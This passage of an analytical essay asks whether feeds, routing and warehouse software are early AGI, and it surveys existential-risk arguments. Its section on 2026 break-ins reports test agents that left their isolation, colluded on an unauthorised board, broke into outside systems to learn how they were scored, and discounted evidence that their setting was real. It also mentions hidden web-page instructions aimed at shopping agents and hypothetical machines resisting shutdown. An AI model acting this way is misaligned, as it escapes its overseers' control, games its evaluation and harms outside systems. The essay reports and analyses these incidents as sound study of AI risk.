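Amazon is also testing a tool that rechecks warehouse staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed spots to busier ones, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). Many managers have resisted such tools, according to internal messages and documents obtained by Business Insider and relayed by IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026). They ignored recommendations, asked engineers to turn off the automatic controls and, at some sites, hid working hours by editing time records. They complained that the software overreacted to brief dips in volume and took people away from urgent work. One manager questioned whether it accounted for physical differences between workers, such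 as a large, strong man clearing a backlog faster than a very small woman of 67.

When Amazon first tried to enforce the recommendations, a manager demanded that it stop and promised to explain later. A product manager paused the enforcement within minutes. The documents nevertheless list enforcement as the goal for 2026 and fewer manual changes as a sign of success. Amazon replied that it is testing the technology in a small number of US warehouses, that managers still make the final staffing decisions, and that the report relied on a few managers' comments and an early planning document.

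Hillis argued that companies build their rules into software until employees can no longer bend them. The documents describe a plan to do roughly that. Managers have been able to stop it so far, but the workers the software would move have probably had much less say.

### When people overrule the program

How often people override the software varies widely from job to job. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers packers in the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) covers buyers at an American car parts retailer. The business school UNC Kenan-Flagler gives figures for shift scheduling at the department store chain Belk.

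| What the program recommends | How often people depart from it | Reported effect of departing |
|---|---|---|
| Which box to use and how to pack it (Alibaba) | 5.8% of packages | Slower packing |
| Which car parts to stop stocking | More than half of recommendations | 5.77% less profit |
| Who works when (Belk) | About half the time | 2% more gross profit |

The car parts figures come from a randomized trial described in George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). For 12 months the retailer honoured the buyers' vetoes in some stores and ignored them in others. The vetoes raised profits by more than 23% on products new to the market, because the program had no sales history for these, while the buyers could ask their suppliers what was selling. Most of the parts were older, so the program still did better than the buyers overall. Belk's gain is weaker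 evidence because it followed a change of practice and may have had another cause.

Sun and colleagues found that packers sometimes depart from the program because they have information it lacks, and sometimes because they can't or won't follow a fiddly instruction. The researchers built a version that predicted which packages a packer was likely to switch to a bigger box and adjusted its instructions beforehand to accommodate this. In a randomized experiment on those packages, the rate of switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8% and the average packing time fell by 4.5%.

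Delivery couriers seem to depart from computed routes most of all. *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) cites a 2018 finding that 75% of deliveries did not follow the prescribed order. It also examines 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai, where couriers chose their own next stop. They preferred the physically nearest stop, even when this would lose them time later. The preference was stronger in rush hour or when they had many parcels left. The median route took 54% longer than the best one available, by the researchers' predictions.

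The researchers calculated the best routes themselves and don't know what guidance the couriers had, so the couriers may not have been disobeying anyone. Actual travel times were longer than the researchers had predicted, by a median of 51%. They conclude that the couriers had no better information about traffic than the model used. But the couriers may have been minimizing something else, such as the risk of arriving when the customer was out, in which case a route that looks wasteful could have been sensible.

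### Hours, pay and fairness

ORION's effect on pay is harder to establish than its effect on routes. According to TDU, the UPS drivers' union contract does not recognise ORION's targets and requires only "a fair day's work for a fair day's pay". Holland and colleagues say that the savings help UPS keep its drivers among the best paid in the industry. Such a contract limits how much a routing program can affect wages, but supervisors can still question drivers closely about their mileage.

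Amazon's staffing tool would most likely affect workers' pay by changing their hours. The planning documents projected that it would save nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year. Amazon calls these figures inaccurate, and as projections they don't show that anyone's pay has fallen. The projected saving is about $28 an hour, roughly what one would expect if Amazon were simply paying for fewer hours. The saving could come from shorter shifts, less overtime or less hiring, each of which would affect different workers.

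In an experiment at Alibaba, reported by UCLA Anderson Review, some workers were led to believe that an algorithm set their workload and others that a manager did. Those who believed it was an algorithm thought the process was fairer and were 15.6% more productive, after adjusting for factors such as actual workload. The experiment had only 50 workers, so the size of the productivity effect is very uncertain. The effect also came from workers' beliefs about the source of their instructions, so it is weak evidence of how good an algorithm's instructions are.

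Some of the people who follow these instructions don't work for the company that issues them. Thousands of small businesses have delivered parcels for Amazon, and *What Trump Delivered for Amazon* (Eidelson, 2026) reports on a federal case about how much control Amazon has over their drivers. A client that can direct another firm's staff through an app may have the power of an employer without the obligations.

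### Instructions compared with feeds

Logistics software determines what a worker does next unless she departs from its instructions, and Alibaba's packers followed their program for 94% of packages. Within a job, this is a much stronger influence than any of the experiments found for feeds, which change the odds that someone will read a post and perhaps shift a few opinions. The software's influence is also much narrower, since a better route saves a driver a few miles but doesn't change what she thinks.

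The objectives help explain this. A far-sighted feed can score higher by changing its users' tastes, but ORION's total doesn't depend on its drivers' politics. A program that learned from workers' overrides might perform better by shaping their habits, but the one at Alibaba adapted to those habits instead.

Much of the power in these cases belongs to the employer. A paper rota also determines who works on Saturday, so deciding shifts is not in itself a sign of intelligence. The software adds good plans and updates them far more often than any supervisor could. ORION, for example, recalculates every delivery route once a minute while the vans are being loaded.

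ORION is intelligent in a modest sense, because it finds good routes for a new list of addresses every morning. It also determines much of what tens of thousands of drivers do all day, so it is good evidence that machine intelligence already shapes what people do, arguably better than feeds are. It is poor evidence, though, of a machine with its own aims. People at UPS had to define a good route before ORION could find one, and at Amazon an impatient manager got the enforcement turned off in a few minutes.

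## Whether narrow systems are growing into general ones

Calling a recommender or a trading program an early form of AGI implies that general systems develop from such programs. General models might have inherited methods from them, or the two might now use the same underlying technology. Narrow systems could also be becoming more general on their own, if skill at one job, such as ranking posts, carries over to others.

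### A different narrow ancestor

Today's general models developed from language software. In 2017 Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer, a neural network design that weighs how much each item in a sequence matters to the others, and tested it mainly on translation. OpenAI then trained transformers to predict the next word of ordinary text, and found that larger ones could attempt tasks such as summarising without separate training for each.

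The writer Robin Sloan, quoted in a blog post by Willison (2026), sees this as a break with all earlier AI. Developers trained AlexNet to recognise objects in photographs and AlphaGo to play Go. They trained language models for a purpose too, but "the mechanism & scale of that training did something new".

Translation is itself a narrow task, though, so a narrow system can be an early form of a general one, and the translation programs of 2017 are good candidates. The case for recommenders and trading programs is weaker, because their connection to general systems is mostly financial. Advertising, which recommenders help to sell, paid for much of the AI research at Google and Meta, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer. Funding is a weak connection, since profits from an unrelated business could have paid for the same research.

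### Writing out a recommendation

Methods are now moving in the other direction, from language models into recommenders. *KUAISHOU Explorer LLM-Rec Challenge 2026* (2026), a paper on a contest named after the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, cites the original transformer paper, OpenAI's early GPT papers and the technical report on Alibaba's language model Qwen3.

A conventional recommender scores each candidate item and sorts the items by score. A generative recommender gives every item a short code and recommends an item by writing out its code one part at a time, much as a language model writes a sentence. Similar items tend to share the first part of their codes. *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes Kuaishou's advertising system, in which each code has three parts and the first part has 16,384 possible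 values.

The program can't simply pick the likeliest value at each step. Suppose, with invented figures, that it is choosing between two possible first parts for a user's next video:

| First part | Its probability | Best second part | Best third part | Probability of the whole code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.12 |

A program that settled on 7 would miss the better video, so Kuaishou's system keeps the 512 most promising partial codes as it goes.

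Other recommenders use an actual language model, which can read a request in plain words and reply with suggestions. They have a much better claim to generality than a program that writes only item codes.

### What the platforms run

X's feed is a halfway case. Its ranker is a transformer, and X says it has removed every "hand-engineered feature", meaning the quantities engineers used to choose and calculate for the network. But by design, it still scores each candidate post independently of the others. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), X published its code in January without the trained network, describing the code as representative of the internal version apart from some changes for scale. In May it added a small two-layer trained model. Outsiders can therefore study the design more easily than they can check how well the full system performs.

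The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a generative recommender in Kuaishou's two main feeds, which have 400 million daily users. In a live comparison with the old system, OneRec alone changed the time people spent in the two apps by 0.01% and 0.06%, both below the 0.1% that Kuaishou treats as the smallest significant change. When a second model chose among OneRec's suggestions, time spent rose by 0.54% and 1.24%. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) puts OneRec's running cost at 10.6% of that of the old system, which selected items in several stages. The saving may be a better reason to switch than the extra viewing.

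Kuaishou also uses the approach for advertising. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 4.2% more revenue than with an earlier system.

Researchers at Meta built a transformer that reads a user's history to help choose advertisements. *LLaTTE* (2026) calls it the company's largest user model and reports a 4.3% rise in conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) on Facebook's feed and Reels. As with language models, its performance improved predictably as the researchers made it larger. This pattern helps in deciding how much computing power to buy, but it describes improvement at one task.

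*ConnectionMind* (2026), also from Meta, describes a short-video recommender that does use a language model. It sends requests from the most active 5% to 10% of users to the full model. For everyone else, the language model identifies in advance which chains of social connections lead to good recommendations, and a smaller, faster program learns to imitate it. Meta tested the system on live traffic, which is weaker evidence of general use than there is for the other systems.

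### Which way skill travels

Recommenders therefore share a design with general models, but not necessarily their abilities. For example, X's ranker has features in common with Grok but can't write an essay.

Some skill passes from general systems to narrow ones. ConnectionMind's small program learns from a language model, and *LLaTTE* found that making models larger helped only when they had information about what items meant as well as who had clicked on them. Evidence of skill passing the other way is much harder to find. OneRec also worked in Kuaishou's local services business, which its developers call generalizability, but its job there was still to choose items for users.

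Researchers could test for transfer by training one of two copies of a general model further on a recommender's logs. If that copy then read contracts or planned journeys better than the other, the logs would be contributing to general ability. Gains in watch time and advertising revenue can't show this, because they come from the task the recommender already had.

Limits on response time and computing power also keep these systems narrow. The core of Kuaishou's advertising model has 160 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, not many more than the 117 million in OpenAI's first GPT, from 2018. Kuaishou's model has to answer in under a tenth of a second, and each processor handles more than 500 requests a second. Xue and colleagues say that the usual ways of training and running language models are not enough for real-time advertising. A company working within those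 limits has good reason to leave out any ability that doesn't help to choose an advertisement. Amazon's DeepFleet likewise borrows the idea of a foundation model but applies it only to warehouse robots.

### Recommenders that plan

So-called agentic recommenders take on a wider range of work than other recommenders. *Autonomous Information Seeking* distinguishes them by their planning, memory and use of tools. Suppose a woman wants a week by the sea for under €900. A conventional recommender ranks hotels by how likely she is to book them. One based on a language model can suggest a few resorts from a written request, but it mostly just responds to what she types. An agentic one might ask for her dates, divide the job into flights and lodging, call other programs to search and rank the options, and check the total against her budget. It might also remember that she hates early flights, and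 search again if its choice sells out.

In this arrangement, the language model uses the old ranker as one of its tools. The language model makes the combined system more general, but the ranker itself has not become more general.

The survey arranges recommenders on a scale from passive rankers (level 0) to an "AGI-Level Society" of cooperating programs (level 6), which it includes only as a conceptual endpoint. The number of papers it found on agentic recommendation roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, to more than 90. This growth shows researchers' interest but is weak evidence of what companies run, and the survey notes that many of the systems still produce a ranked list as their final output. *CORAL* (2026), which proposes a way to connect language models to working recommenders, says such agents still have trouble choosing the right tool, giving it the right inputs and recovering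 from failures.

Simpler assistants are already in use. *The Agentic Economy* (2025) cites Amazon's Rufus, which lets shoppers look up orders and compare products in ordinary language. Rufus works only within Amazon, however, and the feeds at X, Kuaishou and Meta don't do tasks such as planning a holiday.

### When the audience is another program

A personal agent is a general language model that acts for one user across many services. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling such agents, explains that the model receives the user's request and a record of its actions so far, then names the next action, such as reading an email or making a bank transfer. It repeats this until it judges the task complete. The paper's examples include Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark. OpenAI's agent, Dots, can browse and buy through accounts the user connects, and Fortune reported in December 2026 that it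 had become available to subscribers paying $20 a month. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in six weeks.

When an agent shops for someone, the recommender shows its suggestions to a program, and some of its influence over the person may pass to the agent. The amount should depend on the kind of choice. Abdollahpouri and colleagues think people can most safely delegate a decision when they can state their preferences in advance, the agent can check the outcome and mistakes do little harm. Booking a nonstop return flight for under $500 meets all three conditions. Choosing what to watch tonight meets only the last, because people often don't know what they want until they see it, and no agent can verify that they enjoyed it. If that is right, feeds will keep most of their influence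 over entertainment but lose some of it over shopping. This forecast rests on reasoning, and the number of Muse accounts doesn't test it, because people may set up an agent but seldom let it decide anything.

Even in shopping, agents and recommenders may share influence over what people buy. If an agent buys one of ten pairs of earbuds suggested by a shop's recommender, the recommender has still excluded every other pair. Sellers will also have a reason to try to influence the agent, for example by inflating product data or hiding instructions to the language model in a web page. *The Agentic Economy* expects some websites that depend on advertising to resist agents altogether. Meta, which owns both Muse and some of the largest feeds, might keep much of its influence whether the agent or the recommender chooses.

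None of this would mean that feeds had grown into general systems. Cars took over the work of horses without descending from them.

### Drexler's many services

Narrow systems might also add up to general intelligence without any one of them becoming general. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the best-known case for this idea, which it calls "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document, and then stops. It may need wide knowledge, since a good translator knows some chemistry and history, but it uses that knowledge only to translate.

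Drexler assumes that AI will make it possible to automate more and more human tasks. AI research consists of such tasks, including interpreting a request, suggesting a design, and building and testing the result. He concludes that AI will automate these too, and that a collection of AI services will eventually include one that develops new services. The collection could then build a program for any ability it lacks when somebody needs it. In his slides for a talk that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he wrote that "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". He counts the collection's capacity to add abilities as general intelligence, although no single program in it can do everything.

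A recommender feed, a trading program and a route planner could all belong to such a collection of services. But none of them makes the other services, and companies leave that work to people or to general models.

Richard Ngo raised several objections to Drexler's proposal in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Many tasks don't divide neatly. For example, to write his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that job. People also use the same few mental faculties for most of what they do, so building those once may take less work than rebuilding them for every service. And a program that could combine services to perform any task would need broad knowledge and long-term planning, which would make it look a lot like the general agent Drexler hoped to do without. Ngo guessed that Drexler would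 divide this program into services too, in which case the disagreement is about whether the divided version could compete with a single agent.

### One model in many roles

The objection about shared faculties has held up best. OpenAI published GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report, and companies have since built many services on a few general models. Matthew Barnett explains the economics in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 post. Suppose a company can either spend $1 trillion to automate each task from scratch, or spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion to adapt it to each task. One task costs the same either way, but ten tasks cost $10 trillion from scratch and about $1.01 trillion with the general model. The figures are hypothetical, and the conclusion depends on adaptation being cheap, as it has been for language models.

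Drexler conceded part of this in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, also from 2023. He wrote that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models showed that a single technology could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He added that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. But he pointed out that developers adapt general models to particular jobs, which makes the models cheaper and more reliable. In the more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that AI has continued to develop in the direction he described, because developers increasingly combine several models and tools in one system.

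Both sides can point to the same products. A commenter on Barnett's post said that the field had produced three big laboratories with three big models, the opposite of Drexler's modular world. Barnett replied that GPT-4 was still a bounded service. The personal agents of 2026 weaken that reply because they pursue a user's goals over many steps. A general model that hands out work to other programs is also close to the overseer Ngo described. But these agents still rely on specialised tools, as Drexler expected.

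Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) revive the idea for language models in *Distributional AGI Safety*, arguing that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might search for company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse the trends, while a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. They expect specialists to remain in use because the most capable model is too expensive for most jobs. Another report from Google DeepMind, *From AGI to ASI*, places cooperation at a later stage, when agents that are already AGIs combine into something even more capable.

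The case that AGI would first arrive as a patchwork of specialized systems was stronger in 2025, when Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. Models now often finish tasks that would take a person a day or more, so a single model leaves fewer gaps for specialized systems to fill.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest recognising a patchwork AGI by whether a group of systems routinely solves problems, in enough different fields, that no member can solve alone. A further test for feeds and route planners would be to remove the language models from the group and see whether the remaining programs could do anything together besides rank posts and plan routes.

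## Where the risks attributed to AGI begin

People who warn that AI could destroy civilisation mean an existential catastrophe, either human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. They rarely have software such as route planners in mind. Writers who take that possibility seriously disagree about when the danger starts. Some think it starts at a level of ability far beyond that of recommender systems and trading programs, while others think these programs already add to it. A third group accepts that the programs do harm but expects society to cope, as it has with earlier technologies.

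### A threshold of ability

The older view is that the danger begins with a system that can plan across many domains and stop people from correcting it. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this decisive risk, meaning one abrupt event, caused by very capable AI, that kills everyone or leaves humanity unable to recover.

The view usually combines the orthogonality thesis with a second claim, instrumental convergence. Whatever a system's final goal is, it will probably achieve it better if it stays switched on and has more money, energy or computing power, so systems with very different goals may seek the same things. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have a reason to stop its owners from switching it off. Kasirzadeh explains that this could escalate, because each computer the machine acquired would help it acquire the next, and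 nothing would limit it the way a shortage of prey limits predators.

This reasoning doesn't apply to a feed. X's ranker might collect more replies over its lifetime if no engineer ever replaced it, but it has no information about engineers and can only score posts. A billion more users wouldn't change that, so on this view a feed's reach doesn't bring it closer to the threshold. An execution algorithm likewise does nothing to stop a trader from halting it.

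Nobody knows at what level of ability useful assistance becomes an existential danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) does not establish such a level, and concludes that there is "no universal sequence from capability to existential harm". Much depends on what people have connected a system to, so a mediocre program that runs a power grid may pose more risk than a brilliant one that only answers questions.

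Narrow systems can also be dangerous when people misuse them. Kasirzadeh cites research showing that people could use drug-discovery software to design toxic substances. Such software doesn't plan or resist correction, so a threshold based on those abilities would miss it.

### Harms that add up

Kasirzadeh proposes a second route, accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society's resilience until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

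Suppose, to use invented figures, that a country can withstand any shock up to a size of 100, and that AI-related harms lower this limit by 5 a year. After nine years the limit is 55, so a shock of 60 would bring the country down. If courts, regulators and voters restore 3 points a year, the limit takes 21 years to fall below 60, and if they restore 5, it stays at 100.

Kasirzadeh cites research on the social risks of recommenders and uses a small trading error that sets off a chain of automated responses to show how a fault can spread. But the paper's main scenario takes place in 2040 and relies on more capable successors to these systems. AI assistants inside recommender systems keep adapting their attempts to manipulate people, and trading systems with advanced AI cause failures that go beyond "simple flash crashes". The scenario ends with an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across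 three continents. Today's recommenders and trading programs could cause some of the early damage in this scenario, but not the final cyberattack.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, so a crisis in one region can quickly reach all the others, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but it is a poor example of permanent collapse, since most of the economies it disrupted recovered.

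Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People who notice a harm may protest, regulate or change what they buy, which can slow or reverse the trend. Two small examples are the ranking change that X says it made after angry replies spread, and the automatic trading pause that helped end the flash crash. In the invented example, such responses are how the country wins back points, and the outcome depends on whether repair keeps up with damage. Jedlička doesn't find this especially reassuring, because he thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could itself set off serious social conflict.

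Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described another slow route in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A program can learn by trial and error how to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, but not how to help that person decide whether to. In his scenario, programs get better at measurable goals faster than at the goals people care about. Companies raise their profits by manipulating customers, and police forces make people feel safe by hiding their own failures. Eventually, human reasoning can no longer compete with the programs, and there may be no single moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

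The post does not mention any existing feed, trading program or route planner. A feed that maximizes clicks fits the first part of the story well, and *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* takes that part to be about special-purpose AI. But by the end of the first part, software is steering whole societies, which requires much more than ranking posts. The second part is about systems that understand the world well enough to seek influence. They behave well while that serves them, then fail together during a crisis. Almost anyone would count those systems as AGI.

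Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people have already handed a "small amount of choices" to algorithms for product recommendation, trading and logistics, but that individual humans still guide most economic activity.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well mostly because they need people, and partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Firms need workers, whose pay has been around 60% of American national income for over a century, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, that need would disappear, along with much of the pressure to treat people well. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens.

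Each step would benefit whoever took it, so no AI system would have to seize anything. A remedy in one area could cause problems in another. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and supported everyone who had lost a job, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

This process is gradual, but it still requires AI to be general. Kulveit and colleagues say that earlier machines, such as the calculator, took over narrow tasks, and people could move into other work. They expect AI to be different because it may compete with people at nearly every cognitive task. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which maps the same route, also starts from "AIs with general capabilities". ORION plans delivery routes, but UPS still needs drivers. Because the argument for gradual disempowerment depends on AI becoming general, it does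 not show that feeds and route planners are already an existential danger.

### Making other dangers worse

Hoang, who used the orthogonality thesis to argue that recommenders are dangerous, also made an argument that doesn't depend on how capable they are. In the 2020 discussion that Grimes started, Hoang borrowed the idea of a risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to survive without itself causing one. Hoang thought recommenders were a major risk factor because they direct billions of people's attention away from the most pressing problems. If everybody were following a political scandal during a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19, fewer people would be working on the pandemic.

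A formula from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* shows how a small influence could matter:

existential risk = chance of a catastrophe × (1 − chance that it stops short of being existential)

Suppose the chance of a terrible pandemic is 10%, and civilisation would recover from it 99 times out of 100. The existential risk is then 0.1%. If distraction and distrust spread by recommender feeds lowered the chance of recovery to 98%, the risk would double to 0.2%, even though the feeds had not caused the pandemic. If they lowered it only to 98.99%, the risk would rise to 0.101%. Nobody has measured which of these is closer to the truth.

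Others in the discussion doubted that the effect was large. One participant had been most alarmed by a claim that disinformation spreads six times faster than the truth. Another replied with studies suggesting that fake news and echo chambers are smaller problems than many people think, and asked whether there was any evidence that citizens know less than they did before social media. The response was a survey showing a widening gap in trust between well-informed people and everyone else, which is weak evidence about what citizens know.

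Later research gives these doubters some support, since neither the Meta experiment nor Garrett's study found signs that people ended up significantly worse informed. But Hoang's argument was mainly about attention, and the evidence on that is a little more favourable to him. In the X experiment, the ranked feed contained far fewer posts by news organisations than the chronological one, although this is far from showing that ranking could cause a failed response to a pandemic. A feed can also direct attention towards a problem, as in Hoang's own example of Bill Gates, who was publishing several videos a week on YouTube during the pandemic.

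### Ordinary harms and slow institutions

A system can do serious damage without being the beginning of a catastrophe. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast society feels the effects will depend on how fast people and organizations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless people change how trials work.

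Narayanan and Kapoor had set out much of this position a year earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" in the sense that people and organizations can stay in control of it, and that its likely downsides, such as inequality, resemble those of earlier technologies. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. Their main remedy is resilience, the ability to absorb harm and adapt to it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they should have made clearer that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones. The harms that people attribute to feeds are mostly diffuse, so on this view they need the same kind of slow institutional work as pollution or road accidents.

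*AI is not normal technology* concedes that the view it opposes, that AI is normal technology, is probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. Its main counterexample is biosecurity, which it considers the most concrete catastrophic risk. Slow adoption offers little protection there, because someone who wants to misuse a model only needs access to it, whereas a hospital may need ten years to reorganise itself around AI.

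The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* responds to a critic who has similar worries and would let governments restrict what AI companies can release. It proposes ways to build resilience without such powers, but admits that governments have been reluctant to invest in them. This is a weakness in the position, because if institutions set the pace, much depends on them doing work they have so far put off.

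### Were feeds the first alignment failure?

Alignment is the degree to which a system does what people want. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell presents social media as an early warning of what happens without it. Companies designed their software to maximize clicks, and according to Russell it learned to make people's views more extreme, because people with extreme views are more predictable. If he is right, social media feeds were the first alignment failure to affect a large part of the world.

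The evidence supports a weaker version of this claim, since Twitter's rankings, and later X's, did not always match what users said they wanted or valued. In simulations, recommenders have learned to change people in order to get more reward later, but nobody has shown that a working feed does this.

Whether a system is misaligned also depends on whose wishes count. A feed that keeps people scrolling against their better judgement fails its users but does what a company that sells advertising asked for. Better engineering would not settle this conflict of interest between the company and its users. The rise of angry replies on X is closer to an alignment failure, because by Bier's account the company itself came to dislike the result.

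Vendrov and Nixon (2019), in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, argued that researchers who want to align AGI should practise on recommenders. These systems have billions of users, so a researcher would soon find out whether an idea worked. Intelligence agencies and marketers constantly try to manipulate recommenders, which makes them a severe test of robustness. Helping users would also be worthwhile in itself. Vendrov and Nixon estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on such services, or 100 million person-years a year. If better alignment improved that time by 1%, it would be worth about a million years of healthy life annually. They guessed that solving the problem for recommenders would solve 1% to 10% of it for AGI, though Vendrov had very little confidence that the figures meant anything.

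In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was not convinced either way about whether recommenders were a major problem. He said that anyone whose real aim was to align AGI should work on whatever seemed best for that, which he didn't expect to be recommenders. In 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note to their article accepting that the evidence of specific harms was "quite weak and speculative", but said their main argument did not depend on that evidence.

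Since then, at least some of the help has gone from general models to recommenders. One of their examples of a better recommender was a feed that detects and filters out text likely to make people angry. In 2024, Piccardi and colleagues built something much like it, using a general language model to detect such text. Companies may have privately learned useful lessons from their feeds, but the published work contains little evidence that researchers learned how to align general models by working on recommenders.

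Vendrov and Nixon also thought their plan could backfire. If people came to trust well-behaved recommenders, they might hand more decisions to AI in general, and the methods that worked on recommenders might fail on more capable systems.

### What carries over to general systems

The most obvious problem that carries over is the use of proxies, such as clicks for what users want or a test score for doing a job well. A system that gets better at raising the proxy may move away from the actual goal, whether it ranks posts or writes software.

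Slow harm may also be hard to notice in AI assistants, as it is in social media feeds. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the answers may make every other explanation harder to consider. A reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong, just as a moderator may find nothing wrong with any single post in a very one-sided feed.

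Li and colleagues think an assistant could influence people more than a feed does. A feed learns from what people click and can only choose among existing posts, whereas an assistant can ask a question, learn what the user is afraid of and write a reply to that fear. If it has a memory, it can continue the next day. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and don't assume that repeated use does harm. They cite studies in which people felt less lonely after using AI companions.

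A general agent would probably be harder to correct than these systems. When a feed promotes the wrong posts, an engineer can change a weight, and the feed can still only rank posts. A general agent can act in many more ways, so it may misbehave in ways its makers didn't think to forbid.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

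Anthropic disclosed four incidents between the end of July and early September in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during similar tests. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly. Anthropic judged this misaligned, though it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

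There seems to be no public record of a feed or a trading program doing anything like this. Trading software has caused larger sudden losses than its owners thought possible. In August 2012, after a faulty update, a program at the broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212, and according to the SEC it cost the firm over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The program sent far too many orders, but sending orders to the exchange was what its makers had intended it to do. The agents in the 2026 tests, by contrast, found their own way into places where nobody had meant them to go.

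The learning programs in Dou and colleagues' simulated market come a little closer, because they found a way to keep profits high that no programmer had suggested, though they did so only by choosing the size of their orders. As with feeds, the trouble with OpenAI's 2026 agents centred on a measure of success. A feed can improve its measure only by choosing which posts to show, while the agents searched for the scoring system itself.

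Both sides of the debate about thresholds can cite these incidents. They show general systems acting outside the setting their makers had chosen, which is part of what people who hold the threshold view fear, but they don't show a system that people were unable to stop. Someone who regards AI as normal technology can reply that the tests were poorly isolated and that better isolation is an ordinary remedy. The incidents are harder to reconcile with the claim that institutions set the pace, because the agents could cause trouble for a business without any business adopting them first.

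A change to a large feed affects more people than any break-in has. The agents would still rank above the feed if the comparison were based on what each system might do next.

### Two lines in European law

The European Union has passed laws based on both comparisons. Its AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which it defines partly by their "significant generality" and their ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their makers must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

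The Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with many users, regardless of whether their software is intelligent. A platform counts as "very large" once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. It must then assess every year whether its service, including its recommender systems, endangers such things as elections, public health or the protection of children, and offer users a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling them.

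The AI Act and the Digital Services Act both use the phrase "systemic risk", but the AI Act applies it to risk from a model's capabilities, and the Digital Services Act to risk from how a widely used service works. X's feed therefore falls under the Digital Services Act's systemic-risk rules but not the AI Act's, and the reverse is true of a powerful new model with a few thousand users. Neither set of rules covers a trading program or a route planner, though financial regulation covers trading programs, and the AI Act has separate provisions for software that allocates tasks to workers according to their behaviour.

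Neither the AI Act's threshold nor the Digital Services Act's fits every danger. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so how far it covers break-ins during tests is uncertain. The Digital Services Act requires platforms of every size to deal with reports of illegal content, but a small platform that did great harm to its few users would not have to do the yearly risk assessment.

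### What each view predicts

The views differ in what they lead one to expect over the next several years, so evidence could separate them.

| Where the danger begins | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
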